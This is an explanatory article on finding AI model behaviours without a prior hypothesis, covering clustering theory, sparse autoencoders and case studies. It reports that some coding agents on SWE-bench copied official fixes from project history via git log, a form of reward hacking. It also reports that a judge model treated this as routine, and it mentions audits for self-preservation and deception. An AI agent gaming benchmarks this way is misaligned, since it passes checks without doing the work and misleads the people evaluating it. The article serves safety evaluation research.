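# Finding Model Behaviours Without a Hypothesis: Unsupervised Grouping of Inputs, Activations and Outputs

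## Finding behaviours without saying in advance what to look for

Unsupervised behaviour discovery is a family of methods that aim to find an AI model's behaviours without specifying in advance what to look for. A behaviour is a regularity in what the model does across many inputs, such as continuing a number sequence or editing a test so that it passes. The methods take a large collection of the model's inputs, its outputs, or the numbers it computed in between, and group similar items together. A person or another model then reads each group and works out what its members share.

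A model's behaviours have to be found because nobody writes them. Developers design a training process, and the model's capabilities emerge from it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

### Directed search

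Most testing of AI models is directed search, which starts from one or more behaviours that someone has already named. It may use a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a known way of marking the answers) or a rule (a pattern that a program looks for in the output, such as any command that alters a test file). Increasingly, it uses a judge, a language model that reads a transcript and scores it against a written rubric.

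Directed search is good at measurement. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a researcher's description of one behaviour, such as self-preservation. Language models then invent scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour, simulate the user and the software tools in each scenario, and score every conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main output is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. On 40 transcripts that the researchers also scored by hand, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. The tool also distinguished nine out of ten models with a deliberately added quirk from their ordinary versions. The tenth model's quirk was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often.

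Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) argue in *Hodoscope* that nobody can count on a judge model to catch a kind of misbehaviour that its instructions don't list. They give an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Some AI agents had run `git log`, a command that lists a project's past changes, and copied the official fix from the history. When a judge model (Claude Opus 4.6) was shown such an action, it called it a routine step. It recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it the report describing the exploit. Better judges may well do better, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

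Some tools search for a broader range of behaviours. Petri, from the AI company Anthropic, has an auditing model hold open-ended conversations with the model under test. Gupta and colleagues recommend it for exploration because it may surface behaviours that nobody expected. The search is still directed, since researchers write the instructions that seed each conversation and the judge scores the transcripts on named dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy.

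### Grouping first, naming afterwards

The alternative is to group items first and name the groups afterwards, if at all. Jain, Murty and Flynn, in *Data Clustering*, define clustering as the unsupervised classification of items into groups, where "unsupervised" means that no one has labelled the items beforehand.

Research on model internals has the same divide. Sharkey and colleagues note that some researchers take a network apart and study what role each part plays, while others start from a human concept and look for the part that corresponds to it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the divide in terms of inputs and outputs. In some tasks the concept is an input ("does this text mention dogs?"), and in others it is an output ("what predicts how many people click on this headline?"). They count a familiar concept as "unknown" if its role in the task is unknown.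 For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

In practice the methods share a procedure with five steps.

1. Collect items. These can be prompts, sampled answers, single words in context, or the individual actions of an agent. A behaviour that never occurs in the collection cannot turn up in a group.
2. Represent each item as a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length.
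3. Choose a similarity: a formula that takes two vectors and returns how alike they are. Cosine similarity, a common choice, compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.
4. Group the items with an algorithm that uses those similarities.
5. Interpret and check. Someone reads a sample from each group, proposes a description, and tests the description on material that played no part in forming the group.

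The second step affects the result more than you might expect from its place in the list, because several quite different things can be turned into numbers.

An embedding is a vector that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It represents what the text says and carries no direct information about how the model under study came to write it. Embeddings can also group texts by an aspect of their content that isn't of interest. Zhong and colleagues have a language model summarise each agent action before embedding it, because raw actions tend to group by software project rather than by what the agent was trying to do.

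Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long vector for every word or word fragment, and researchers can record any of these vectors.

A gradient measures how fast an output would change if each of many quantities were changed slightly and separately. These quantities may be parts of the input, activations, or the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

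An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input, or each internal feature, contributed to the output the model gave. A gradient instead measures how sensitive the output is to changes in each of them. Suppose a model computes 2*a* + 3*b*, and the input is *a* = 5, *b* = 0. The gradient is (2, 3), so the output is more sensitive to *b*, but *b* contributed nothing to the output of 10. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the attribution (10, 0). For real networks, which are more complex, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses a method that passes the output score backwards layer by layer, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The scores on the input then add up to the output, as in the example.

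Groups formed from one kind of vector need not match groups formed from another. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled many answers to the same question from a language model and partitioned them twice, once by embedding and once by attribution, assigning each answer to exactly one group each time. A partition that separated the answers cleanly in one space could separate them poorly in the other, because two answers with the same meaning sometimes depended on different internal features.

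### k-means and HDBSCAN

The best-known grouping algorithm is k-means. The user picks the number of groups, K, and the algorithm places K centres among the data. It assigns every item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. For the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 with K = 2, the centres settle at 1.5 and 9.5. With K = 3, the algorithm has to split one of the pairs, whether or not there is any reason to. If a stray value of 40 is added and K is set back to 2, the partition with the smallest total squared distance between items and their centres puts 40 in its own group and merges the two original pairs.

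In *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, McInnes and Healy (2017) list three faults of k-means: it needs the number of groups in advance, it forces noise into groups, and it implicitly assumes that groups are round, bell-shaped clouds. For exploratory work, they want an algorithm whose output gives some indication when the data contain no clusters, whereas k-means always returns K groups.

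Their preferred method, HDBSCAN, treats a cluster as a region where items are dense. It first gives each item a core distance, the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, which is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. It then redefines the distance between two items as the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances. This pushes items in sparse regions away from everything else. For example, a thin line of stray points, each one unit from the next, might run between two dense groups. Simple linking would join the groups along this line. With *k* = 5, a point in the middle of the line has its fifth-nearest neighbour three units away, so it now counts as three units from its nearest neighbour, and the two groups form separate clusters well before the line connects them.

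The algorithm next raises the linking distance from zero and records which groups form and merge, producing a tree of nested groups. It discards branches smaller than a minimum size set by the user, then keeps the non-overlapping set of remaining clusters that persist over the widest range of densities. It leaves all other points unassigned, as noise. This suits data that are mostly unremarkable, but a rare behaviour with fewer examples than the minimum size also ends up in the noise.

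### Spectral clustering by hand

Spectral clustering needs only pairwise similarities, so it works on any items that can be compared. It links the items into a graph and uses the graph's eigenvectors to find the groups. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) derives the method in several ways, and an example with four inputs is enough to show the main one.

Suppose inputs 1 and 2 have similarity 0.9, inputs 3 and 4 have similarity 0.9, inputs 2 and 3 have similarity 0.1, and every other pair has 0. The inputs form a chain with a weak link in the middle. Write the similarities into a matrix *W*. Add up each row to get the input's degree, its total similarity to the others: 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix *D*. The graph Laplacian is *L* = *D* − *W*:

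| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

An eigenvector of *L* is a list of four numbers that *L* merely rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The chain looks the same from either end, so each eigenvector has the form (*a*, *b*, *b*, *a*) or (*a*, *b*, −*b*, −*a*). The first form gives the eigenvalues 0 and 1.8. The second leads to the equation λ² − 2λ + 0.18 = 0, whose solutions are 1 ± √0.82, or about 0.094 and 1.906. In increasing order:

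| Eigenvalue | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.094 | 0.53 | 0.47 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 1.8 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.906 | 0.47 | −0.53 | 0.53 | −0.47 |

The first eigenvector is constant, so it does not separate the inputs into groups. The second is positive on inputs 1 and 2 and negative on inputs 3 and 4, so its signs split the inputs into {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

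This works because the second eigenvector keeps the differences between linked inputs small, especially where the links are strong. For any list that gives each input a number, the total difference is the sum over all links of the squared difference between the two inputs' numbers, multiplied by the link's similarity. Among lists of unit length that sum to zero, the second eigenvector has the smallest total, which equals its eigenvalue. Here the total is 0.094. The two strong links together contribute less than 0.006, and nearly all the rest comes from the weak link. von Luxburg shows that finding the balanced cut of a graph with the least similarity across it is the same problem with one added restriction, that the list may contain only two distinct values. The restricted problem is computationally intractable for large graphs, so spectral clustering drops the restriction. The resulting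 cut is not guaranteed to be close to the best one.

The eigenvalues also suggest how many groups there are. The gaps between successive eigenvalues are about 0.09, 1.71 and 0.11, and the large gap after the second eigenvalue suggests two groups. This rule of thumb is called the eigengap heuristic. The reasoning is that without the weak link, the graph would split into two separate pieces and *L* would have exactly two eigenvalues of zero. The weak link raises the second one slightly above zero. For more than two groups, the usual method takes as many eigenvectors as there are groups, uses each item's entries in them as its coordinates, and runs k-means on those coordinates.

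The heuristic becomes less useful as groups become less distinct. If the middle similarity rises to 0.9, so that the chain has no weak link, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.53, 1.8 and 3.07. The last two gaps are now equal, so the heuristic can't be used to choose the number of groups. Yet the signs of the second eigenvector still split the chain into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so someone who looked only at the groups would see no change. Von Luxburg also warns that results can be quite sensitive to how the user builds the graph, and recommends versions of *L* that adjust for degree, since the plain version can isolate single items.

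### Sparse autoencoders

The algorithms so far put an item in at most one group at a time, but a single sentence can be in Arabic, angry and about football. Dictionary learning allows for this overlap by describing each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

An SAE is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of feature values *z*, usually much longer than *x*, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from *z*. In one common version, training minimises

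‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute values of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Other versions keep only the few largest values and set the rest to zero. Each feature groups together the texts on which it is active. To name a feature, researchers typically show a language model some texts with high values and some with low ones and ask what sets the high ones apart. They then have a model label other texts by that description and measure how well the labels agree with the feature's actual values. Early work on a small language model found features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers.

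SAEs have well-documented limits. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation, so the SAE's features evidently leave something out. The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. SAEs trained on general web-style data mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had one. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs often do worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept specified in advance, but argue that SAEs are mainly useful for producing a list of candidate concepts, which those simpler methods cannot do.

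### From a group to a behaviour

A group with a plausible description is still only a candidate behaviour. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, distinguish patterns from a handful of striking examples by expressing each candidate as a claim about frequency and testing it statistically. One such claim is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel exceeds 100 words more than 20% of the time. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false claims among those that a method reports. It ranged from 0.4 to 0.95 for several methods in which a language model proposes behaviours with no statistical filter. Using half of the queries for fresh tests and keeping only the claims with strong enough evidence lowered the rate to around the target of 0.1, but also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

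Those figures are for language models that propose behaviours, and a clustering pipeline might do better or worse. But the fifth step of the procedure often uses such a model to name each group, so the problem is unlikely to disappear.

If a group passes the check and the behaviour is real, researchers may have már documented it, it may be an unexpected example of a familiar category, or it may be new. Only the last two would justify the extra effort over directed search, which can cover documented behaviours with a longer list and a better judge. The question from here on is whether these methods reveal safety-relevant behaviours that nobody anticipated, or mainly recover what researchers already knew or expected.

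## What is still assumed when no hypothesis is stated

Unsupervised grouping is "hypothesis-free", as researchers sometimes call it, only in the sense that nobody specifies a target behaviour. People still make at least five choices, each of which affects which behaviours can show up.

- They choose the items, and so which behaviours are there to be found.
- They choose the representation, such as an embedding of the text or the activations at a particular layer.
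- They choose the distance. Suppose three coding agents opened and edited the following numbers of files: (4, 4), (40, 40) and (4, 1). Cosine similarity pairs the first agent with the second, since both edited every file they opened. Straight-line distance pairs the first with the third, because both did little.
- They choose the number of groups, or a setting that controls how fine the groups are. A coarse grouping may bury ten cases of test tampering among a thousand ordinary debugging sessions, and a very fine one may scatter them.
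- They choose who names the groups, and two people can read the same group differently.

Two theorems show that some choices of this kind are unavoidable.

### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1965, Satosi Watanabe published the ugly duckling theorem. He showed that if every possible predicate (a description that is true or false of a thing, such as "is white") counts equally, any two distinguishable things share exactly as many predicates as any other two. An ugly duckling is therefore as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

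Take three transcripts of coding agents. In A, the agent edits a test in a Python project. In B, it edits a test in a Java project. In C, it works on a Python project and leaves the tests alone. If predicates that pick out the same transcripts count as one, a predicate amounts to a yes or no for each transcript, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them:

| Predicate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a test and leaves the tests alone | no | no | no |
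| Edits a test in a Python project | yes | no | no |
| Works on a Java project | no | yes | no |
| Leaves the tests alone | no | no | yes |
| Edits a test | yes | yes | no |
| Works on a Python project | yes | no | yes |
| Works on a Java project or leaves the tests alone | no | yes | yes |
| Is a transcript | yes | yes | yes |

A, B and C all share "is a transcript". A and B also share "edits a test", A and C share "works on a Python project", and B and C share the clumsy predicate with "or" in it. So every pair shares 2 of the 8 predicates.

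With *n* items there are 2ⁿ predicates. A predicate shared by two particular items is true of both and can be true or false of each of the other *n* − 2, so any two items share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson measures the degree of resemblance between two items by dividing the number of predicates they share by the number that at least one of them satisfies. For any finite *n*, this gives one third for every pair.

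Blumson examines several rules for excluding predicates like "works on a Java project or leaves the tests alone", which may not seem like real similarities, and finds that the rules don't help. If only predicates that are true of something count, every pair still ties at one third, because the discarded predicate was never shared. If only the most specific predicates count (those true of A alone, B alone or C alone), every pair ties at zero. Blumson's solution is to weight each shared property by how natural or important it is.

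Preferring short descriptions does not supply the weights either, because a description's length depends on which words we start with. We can call a transcript "crossed" if it edits a test in a Java project or leaves the tests alone in a Python project. B and C are crossed, and A is not. Someone whose basic words were "edits a test" and "crossed" could describe all three transcripts as briefly as we can, but would need a long definition for "Python project". *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) puts the theorem in the same class as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented colour word that fits every emerald examined so far as well as "green" does.

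In model analysis, any measure of similarity therefore assigns weights to features, even if nobody has stated them. When Zhong and colleagues found that raw agent actions tended to group by software project, the embedding was in effect giving the project more weight than the agent's purpose. *Prior knowledge*, an article on pattern recognition, treats the theorem as evidence that a mechanical learner needs some prior sense of what is significant. The same presumably applies to attempts to find, without labelled examples, what a model knows.

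But the theorem does not count against a grouping that uses weights, and the researcher need not supply them. The weights implicit in a model's activations come largely from its training, so groups of activations may reflect distinctions that affect the model's output. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the distance measure.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Settling on a representation and a distance leaves a further problem. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers clustering functions, which take the distances between items and return a partition. Three properties seem reasonable to ask for:

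- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged.
- Richness: for every possible partition, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: the partition stays the same if distances within groups shrink or stay put while distances between groups grow or stay put.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering function can have scale invariance, richness and consistency together. Richness is the property closest to "hypothesis-free". *Why I Don't Buy Clustering Axioms* (2009), a sceptical blog post about the theorem, describes richness as having no bias that prohibits any particular partition.

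Three inputs are enough to show why the properties conflict. Richness requires that some distances put the inputs in three separate groups and others put them all in one. Suppose distances of 4, 5 and 6 give three groups, and distances of 1, 1 and 1 give one. Scale invariance means that multiplying the second set by 10, to get 10, 10 and 10, still gives one group. But increasing every distance in the first set can also give 10, 10 and 10. Those are all distances between groups, so consistency requires that there still be three groups, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for other numbers, since a large enough multiplier makes every distance in the second set larger than those in the first.

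Real methods lack at least one of the properties. A method that links the closest items until K groups remain lacks richness, because it can never return K + 1 groups. A method that links every pair closer than a fixed cutoff lacks scale invariance. This is a practical problem for activations because their typical size can differ from layer to layer, so a cutoff that works at one layer may merge everything at another.

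Setting the cutoff at half the largest distance solves that problem but loses consistency. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 are 2 apart, and both are 3 away from input 3. The cutoff is 1.5, so all three inputs are in separate groups. If input 3 moves until it is 5 away from the others, the cutoff rises to 2.5 and inputs 1 and 2 merge, although the distance between them has not changed.

It's debatable whether consistency is desirable. Suppose a method treats four inputs at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 as one group. If they move to 0.99, 1, 2 and 2.01, no distance has grown, so consistency requires that they remain one group, but most people would now see two pairs. Some modified versions of the axioms can also be satisfied together. So the theorem rules out a method that has all three properties on every dataset, but it doesn't show that any particular grouping is wrong. A sensible response is to report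 how the method determines how fine its groups are, and to check whether the interesting groups still appear under a different setting.

### When a bias becomes a hypothesis

Discovery can still be hypothesis-free, it seems, despite these assumptions. A bias makes some groupings more likely than others, whereas a hypothesis about the answer names a particular behaviour or selects for it. Using cosine similarity on activations from a middle layer is a bias, but a researcher could make the same choice whether the model's undiscovered habit was flattery or sabotage. One way to check for a hypothesis is to ask whether the researchers could write down every choice without mentioning a behaviour, and whether they would keep those choices if they were worried about a different one.

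The line between unsupervised grouping and directed search is not always sharp. An instruction to summarise what an agent was trying to do favours grouping by purpose over grouping by project, but that is still a very broad preference. Adding "and note any interference with the tests" would bring the method close to directed search, as would sampling only prompts about shutting the model down.

Expectations can also influence the results through repeated attempts. A researcher who tries thirty settings and keeps the one with the most sensible-looking groups has selected for what already made sense, even though the code contains no expectations. Behaviours that nobody anticipated are probably most at risk of being discarded, since a group that contains one may well look like a mistake.

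### How many metaphors for time?

A recent dispute shows how much these choices can matter even when the outputs are short and easy to read. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They embedded the answers, plotted them in two dimensions, and reported that they "form just two primary clusters", one for time as a river and one for time as a weaver.

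*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same embedding model and a newer set of 15 language models, collecting 750 metaphors for each of twelve topics, including time. The original plot showed only the two directions in which the embeddings varied most. In the new data, the top two directions captured 25–41% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the variation.

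They then applied three clustering methods to the embeddings without flattening them to two dimensions. One was a mixture model, which describes the data as overlapping clouds and chooses their number by trading fit against complexity. The others were HDBSCAN and the eigengap heuristic from spectral clustering. They also ran all three on 2,150 time metaphors from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. (This set is not the 25-model set behind the original plot.)

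| Method | Groups per topic, new responses | Groups, shared time metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model (128 dimensions) | 22–41 | 42 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 |
| Spectral eigengap | 4–23 | 4 |

Every method found more than two groups for every topic, except at deliberately coarse settings of HDBSCAN and the spectral method. This is good evidence that two groups are too few, but poor evidence for any particular larger number, since the methods' counts range from 4 to 42 on the same 2,150 responses. All three methods also rely on embeddings, so a flaw in the embeddings could distort all of their results.

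Schaeffer and colleagues therefore added a check that used no embeddings, in which a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each response and named whatever it compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 new responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, followed by 33 rarer comparisons. The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that committed to one, the river's share was 85.1%. In the shared responses it was 90.2%, while weaving, supposedly the second cluster, had 3.3%, behind thieves at 4.5%. The labels therefore show one dominant metaphor and many minor ones.

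A summary statistic could easily have hidden this. The effective number of metaphors is the exponential of the entropy of their shares, and it equals the number of metaphors when all are equally common. It was 1.86 for the 617 single-metaphor responses. The individual shares are needed to tell whether a value this close to 2 reflects two clusters, because an even split between two metaphors gives exactly 2, while one metaphor at 88% with twelve others at 1% each gives about 1.9.

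The labels also rest on the assumption that the important thing about a metaphor is what it compares time to. Someone interested in tone might well sort the same responses differently. The assumption fits the claim here, because "river" and "weaver" are both things that time is compared to.

The researchers also disagreed about what counts as similar. Jiang and colleagues used a cosine similarity of 0.8 as the threshold for convergence and compared it with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of around 0.11. But answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of same-prompt answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in general exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this fairer comparison still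 shows some convergence.

Schaeffer and colleagues object to the claimed shape, but do not dispute that models overuse the river metaphor. The shape matters for the remedy because, if the alternatives already occur, a better prompt may bring out more of them. Five rewordings made the embeddings more varied but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. It is also unknown whether the models' answers are less varied than people's, because neither team has a reliable set of human answers and the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time.

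### Three grades of discovery

When a group corresponds to a real behaviour, what we learn from it depends on what people already knew. In a rediscovery, the method finds a behaviour that someone had already documented. An unsought finding is a behaviour that nobody was looking for, but of a kind that researchers had already named. A new finding is an undocumented behaviour of a kind that had no name, and evidence other than the grouping has to confirm it.

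Three questions, asked in order, separate them.

1. Had anyone documented this behaviour, in this model or a comparable one, before the method ran? If so, it is a rediscovery.
2. If not, does any evidence outside the grouping confirm it? Without such evidence it remains a candidate and gets no grade.
3. If the evidence holds up, did an existing list of behaviours, such as a judge's rubric, already have an entry that covers it? If so, it is an unsought finding. If not, it is a new one.

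Evidence on the second question should not depend on the representation that produced the group. The metaphor labels meet this standard, and they are the reason the two-cluster claim fails. An experiment can also meet it by changing the input feature that the group's description mentions and checking whether the behaviour changes. Fresh examples run through the same embedding are weaker evidence, because any artefact of the embedding would probably reappear.

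The third question is the most open to argument, because an entry as vague as "undesirable behaviour" covers everything. The entry has to be specific enough that a person could tell whether a new example belongs to it. For example, when the coding agents copied official fixes out of a project's history, researchers already had a name, reward hacking, for getting credit in a way the task's designers did not intend. The first sighting of this trick would therefore have been an unsought finding, and a method that finds it today has made a rediscovery. A judge model failed to recognise the trick, but that doesn't change the grade, because the question is only whether the category existed.

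Grades can also change, because "undocumented" in practice means that nobody has found an earlier report, and a new finding may turn out to be a rediscovery. Nor do grades measure importance. A new finding may be a harmless verbal habit, which would matter less than a rediscovery showing that a dangerous behaviour persists in a model whose developers thought they had removed it.

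## Grouping inputs by the model's activations

The most direct way to group inputs by a model's activations is to treat two inputs as similar if their activations are close together. If *h*(*x*) is the vector that a chosen layer computes for input *x*, the distance between *x* and *y* is ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*y*)‖ or a measure based on the angle between the two vectors. Since a layer computes a vector for every word, researchers either group single words in context or represent a whole text with one vector, usually the vector at the last word or the average over all words.

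A model computes its output from its activations, so groups of activations might track behaviour more closely than groups of text embeddings. But the distance between two activation vectors depends on every difference between them, including differences that later layers don't use. Suppose a layer's vectors have two numbers and later layers use only the second. Inputs A and B, with vectors (10, 1) and (0, 1), lead to the same output, and input C, with vector (10, −1), leads to a different one. A's vector is 10 away from B's and only 2 away from C's, so a clustering algorithm would group A with C.

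### Word groups, from Elman to BERT

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in very short sentences, then clustered its activations. The clusters separated nouns from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones, although nobody had given the network these categories. Words that predict similar continuations had similar activations. Running k-means on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a far larger chat model, also gives groups already familiar from school grammar, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and place names.

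In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) more systematically studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They ran news sentences through it, kept about 210,000 word occurrences, and merged the nearest activations step by step until 1,000 clusters remained. Three annotators read 279 clusters from the final layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 of the clusters (87.1%) meaningful.

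Grammar and spelling again explain many of the clusters. In 30% of the 1,000 clusters, at least 90% of the words shared a part of speech, and in 23%, at least 90% shared a pattern of capitalisation. Other clusters did not match the standard categories. For example, decimal numbers used as percentages were separate from those used for money. That distinction may have been undocumented, but the evidence for it comes from people reading the clusters, so it remains a candidate. It also has no obvious relevance to safety.

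Two clusters come closer to a safety concern. One contains "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" alongside "Maid", "Nanny" and "housekeeper". It also includes "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that did not indicate anyone's sex. The other contains names from the Arab region, including a "Musa" in a list of footballers. Dalvi and colleagues warn that a loan assessment system should not rely on an applicant's background. Both clusters count as rediscoveries, because researchers had documented gender and ethnic associations in word vectors several years earlier.

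The annotators did not find the other 36 clusters meaningful. Dalvi and colleagues say BERT may have learned relations that people cannot understand. Those clusters could reflect an unanticipated regularity or noise, and reading them is not enough to tell which.

Later work has mostly reduced the resources this kind of clustering needs. Comparing every pair of 200,000 vectors takes about 400 GB of memory. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) instead learns a fixed set of codes and assigns each word to one of them. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) processes activations as a stream. Each activation joins a region if it lies within a set distance of that region's first member, and otherwise starts a new region. This method needs roughly a thousandth as much text as a comparable sparse autoencoder (SAE).

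### An agent that looks for features

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system that takes a request such as "find features related to Spanish" and searches a model's SAE features for them. The system generates prompts and records which features are active on each. It then links every prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours and splits this graph into densely connected communities. It uses statistical tests to find features that are unusually active in one set of prompts. A language model then screens these candidates, and it kept between 0.2% and 4.0% of them for the five language families tested.

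A test of the graph on its own used 500 prompts in each of 20 languages and compared the groups with the prompts' actual languages. The adjusted Rand index measures how much two partitions agree on which pairs of items belong together. It is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for random ones. The silhouette score uses no labels and is higher when items are closer to their own group than to the next nearest group.

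| Method | Agreement with languages (adjusted Rand index) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour graph | 0.315 | 0.005 |
| Step-by-step merging | 0.130 | 0.078 |
| k-means | 0.118 | 0.112 |

The two scores rank the methods in opposite orders. Someone who had no language labels and chose a method by its silhouette score would have picked the one that matched the languages worst. The graph's advantage is also fragile. In a smaller run, with 17 languages and 200 prompts per language, its agreement with the true languages was only 0.02 to 0.03 across 18 settings. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute this to the smaller amount of data.

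The system was meant to rediscover the languages, because a benchmark requires known answers. The same is true of two neurons it found in a small code-writing model, one for single quotation marks and one for double, which other researchers had already identified by hand in about a day. The larger limitation is that the tests require prompts already labelled by group, so the system helps a user who knows the topic but not the feature. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work.

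### When one input belongs in several groups

The sentence "Je suis désolé, mais je ne peux pas vous aider" ("I'm sorry, but I can't help you") is a polite refusal in French, but a partition has to put it in only one group.

Suppose each of these properties adds a vector to the activation, with length 3 for French and length 1 for the other two. Suppose also that the vectors are at right angles to each other and that all eight combinations of the properties are equally common. With K = 2, k-means separates French from everything else, because that leaves an average squared distance of 0.5 from the group centres, whereas separating refusals from the rest would leave 2.5. Each group then contains half the refusals, so neither can be identified as the refusal group. With K = 8, each combination gets its own group, and refusals are spread over four of them. Twenty such properties would have more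 than a million combinations.

An SAE can describe the same sentence with three active features, and the refusal feature would be active on refusals in any language. Twenty properties need only twenty features, so an SAE is the better tool when behaviours combine freely. A partition may do better when a behaviour depends on a particular combination. If a model gave dangerous advice only to polite requests in French, a fine enough partition would isolate those requests, whereas an SAE might show only the familiar features for politeness and French, with nothing to mark the combination.

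The two forms are closely related. In the blog post *SAEs you can see*, SAEs trained on points in a plane behave as a clustering algorithm when they may use only one feature per point. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses SAEs with only 5 to 50 features to sort sentences from models' reasoning into a taxonomy. The number of features is a guess at how many kinds of reasoning there are, much like K in k-means.

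### RISE: features of reasoning steps

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and in a single response they may check an earlier result and switch approaches. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes RISE, a method for finding such behaviours without defining them first. Its main experiments use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model.

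1. The model answers 500 questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems.
2. A program splits each answer into steps of about a sentence, using the marker that separates them.
3. The researchers run the text through the model again and record one layer's activation at each marker, which stands for the step.
4. They train an SAE with 2,048 features on these activations. Each feature has a direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction.
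5. GPT-5 labels every step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. The researchers note which features are most active on each kind of step and plot their directions on a map.
6. They average the directions specific to reflection into a single vector *w* of length 1, and change the activation at each step to *h* + α(*w* · *h*)*w* while the model is working. Setting α to −1 removes the part of the activation that lies along *w*, and setting it to 1 doubles that part.

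Stronger steering changed the number of reflection steps more. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model averaged 90.5 reflection steps without steering, 58.6 with α at −1.5, 73.6 at −1, 131.0 at 1 and 166.9 at 1.5. The same directions also worked on science and logic questions that the SAE had not been trained on.

Reflection and backtracking, however, are rediscoveries. Earlier papers had studied both, and GPT-5 received their definitions before anyone looked at the features. The SAE's training was unsupervised, but the researchers used those labels to choose which features to examine. The separation of long answers from short ones is also a rediscovery, since earlier work had found it in activations. An unnamed behaviour would have to be among the steps labelled "other". The features for those steps are scattered across the map, and Zhang and colleagues describe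 them only as a possible mixture of behaviours.

The paper presents one behaviour, confidence, as new. To find it, the researchers gave every feature direction a score, adjusted the scores to make the model's next-word predictions as certain as possible, and kept the directions with the highest scores. Steering with these directions cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question in thirty. The effect is real, but the researchers chose the target in advance, based on earlier research into models' certainty. The method is better described as a directed search through an unsupervised dictionary, and the directions it found largely suppress reflection and backtracking, which already had names.

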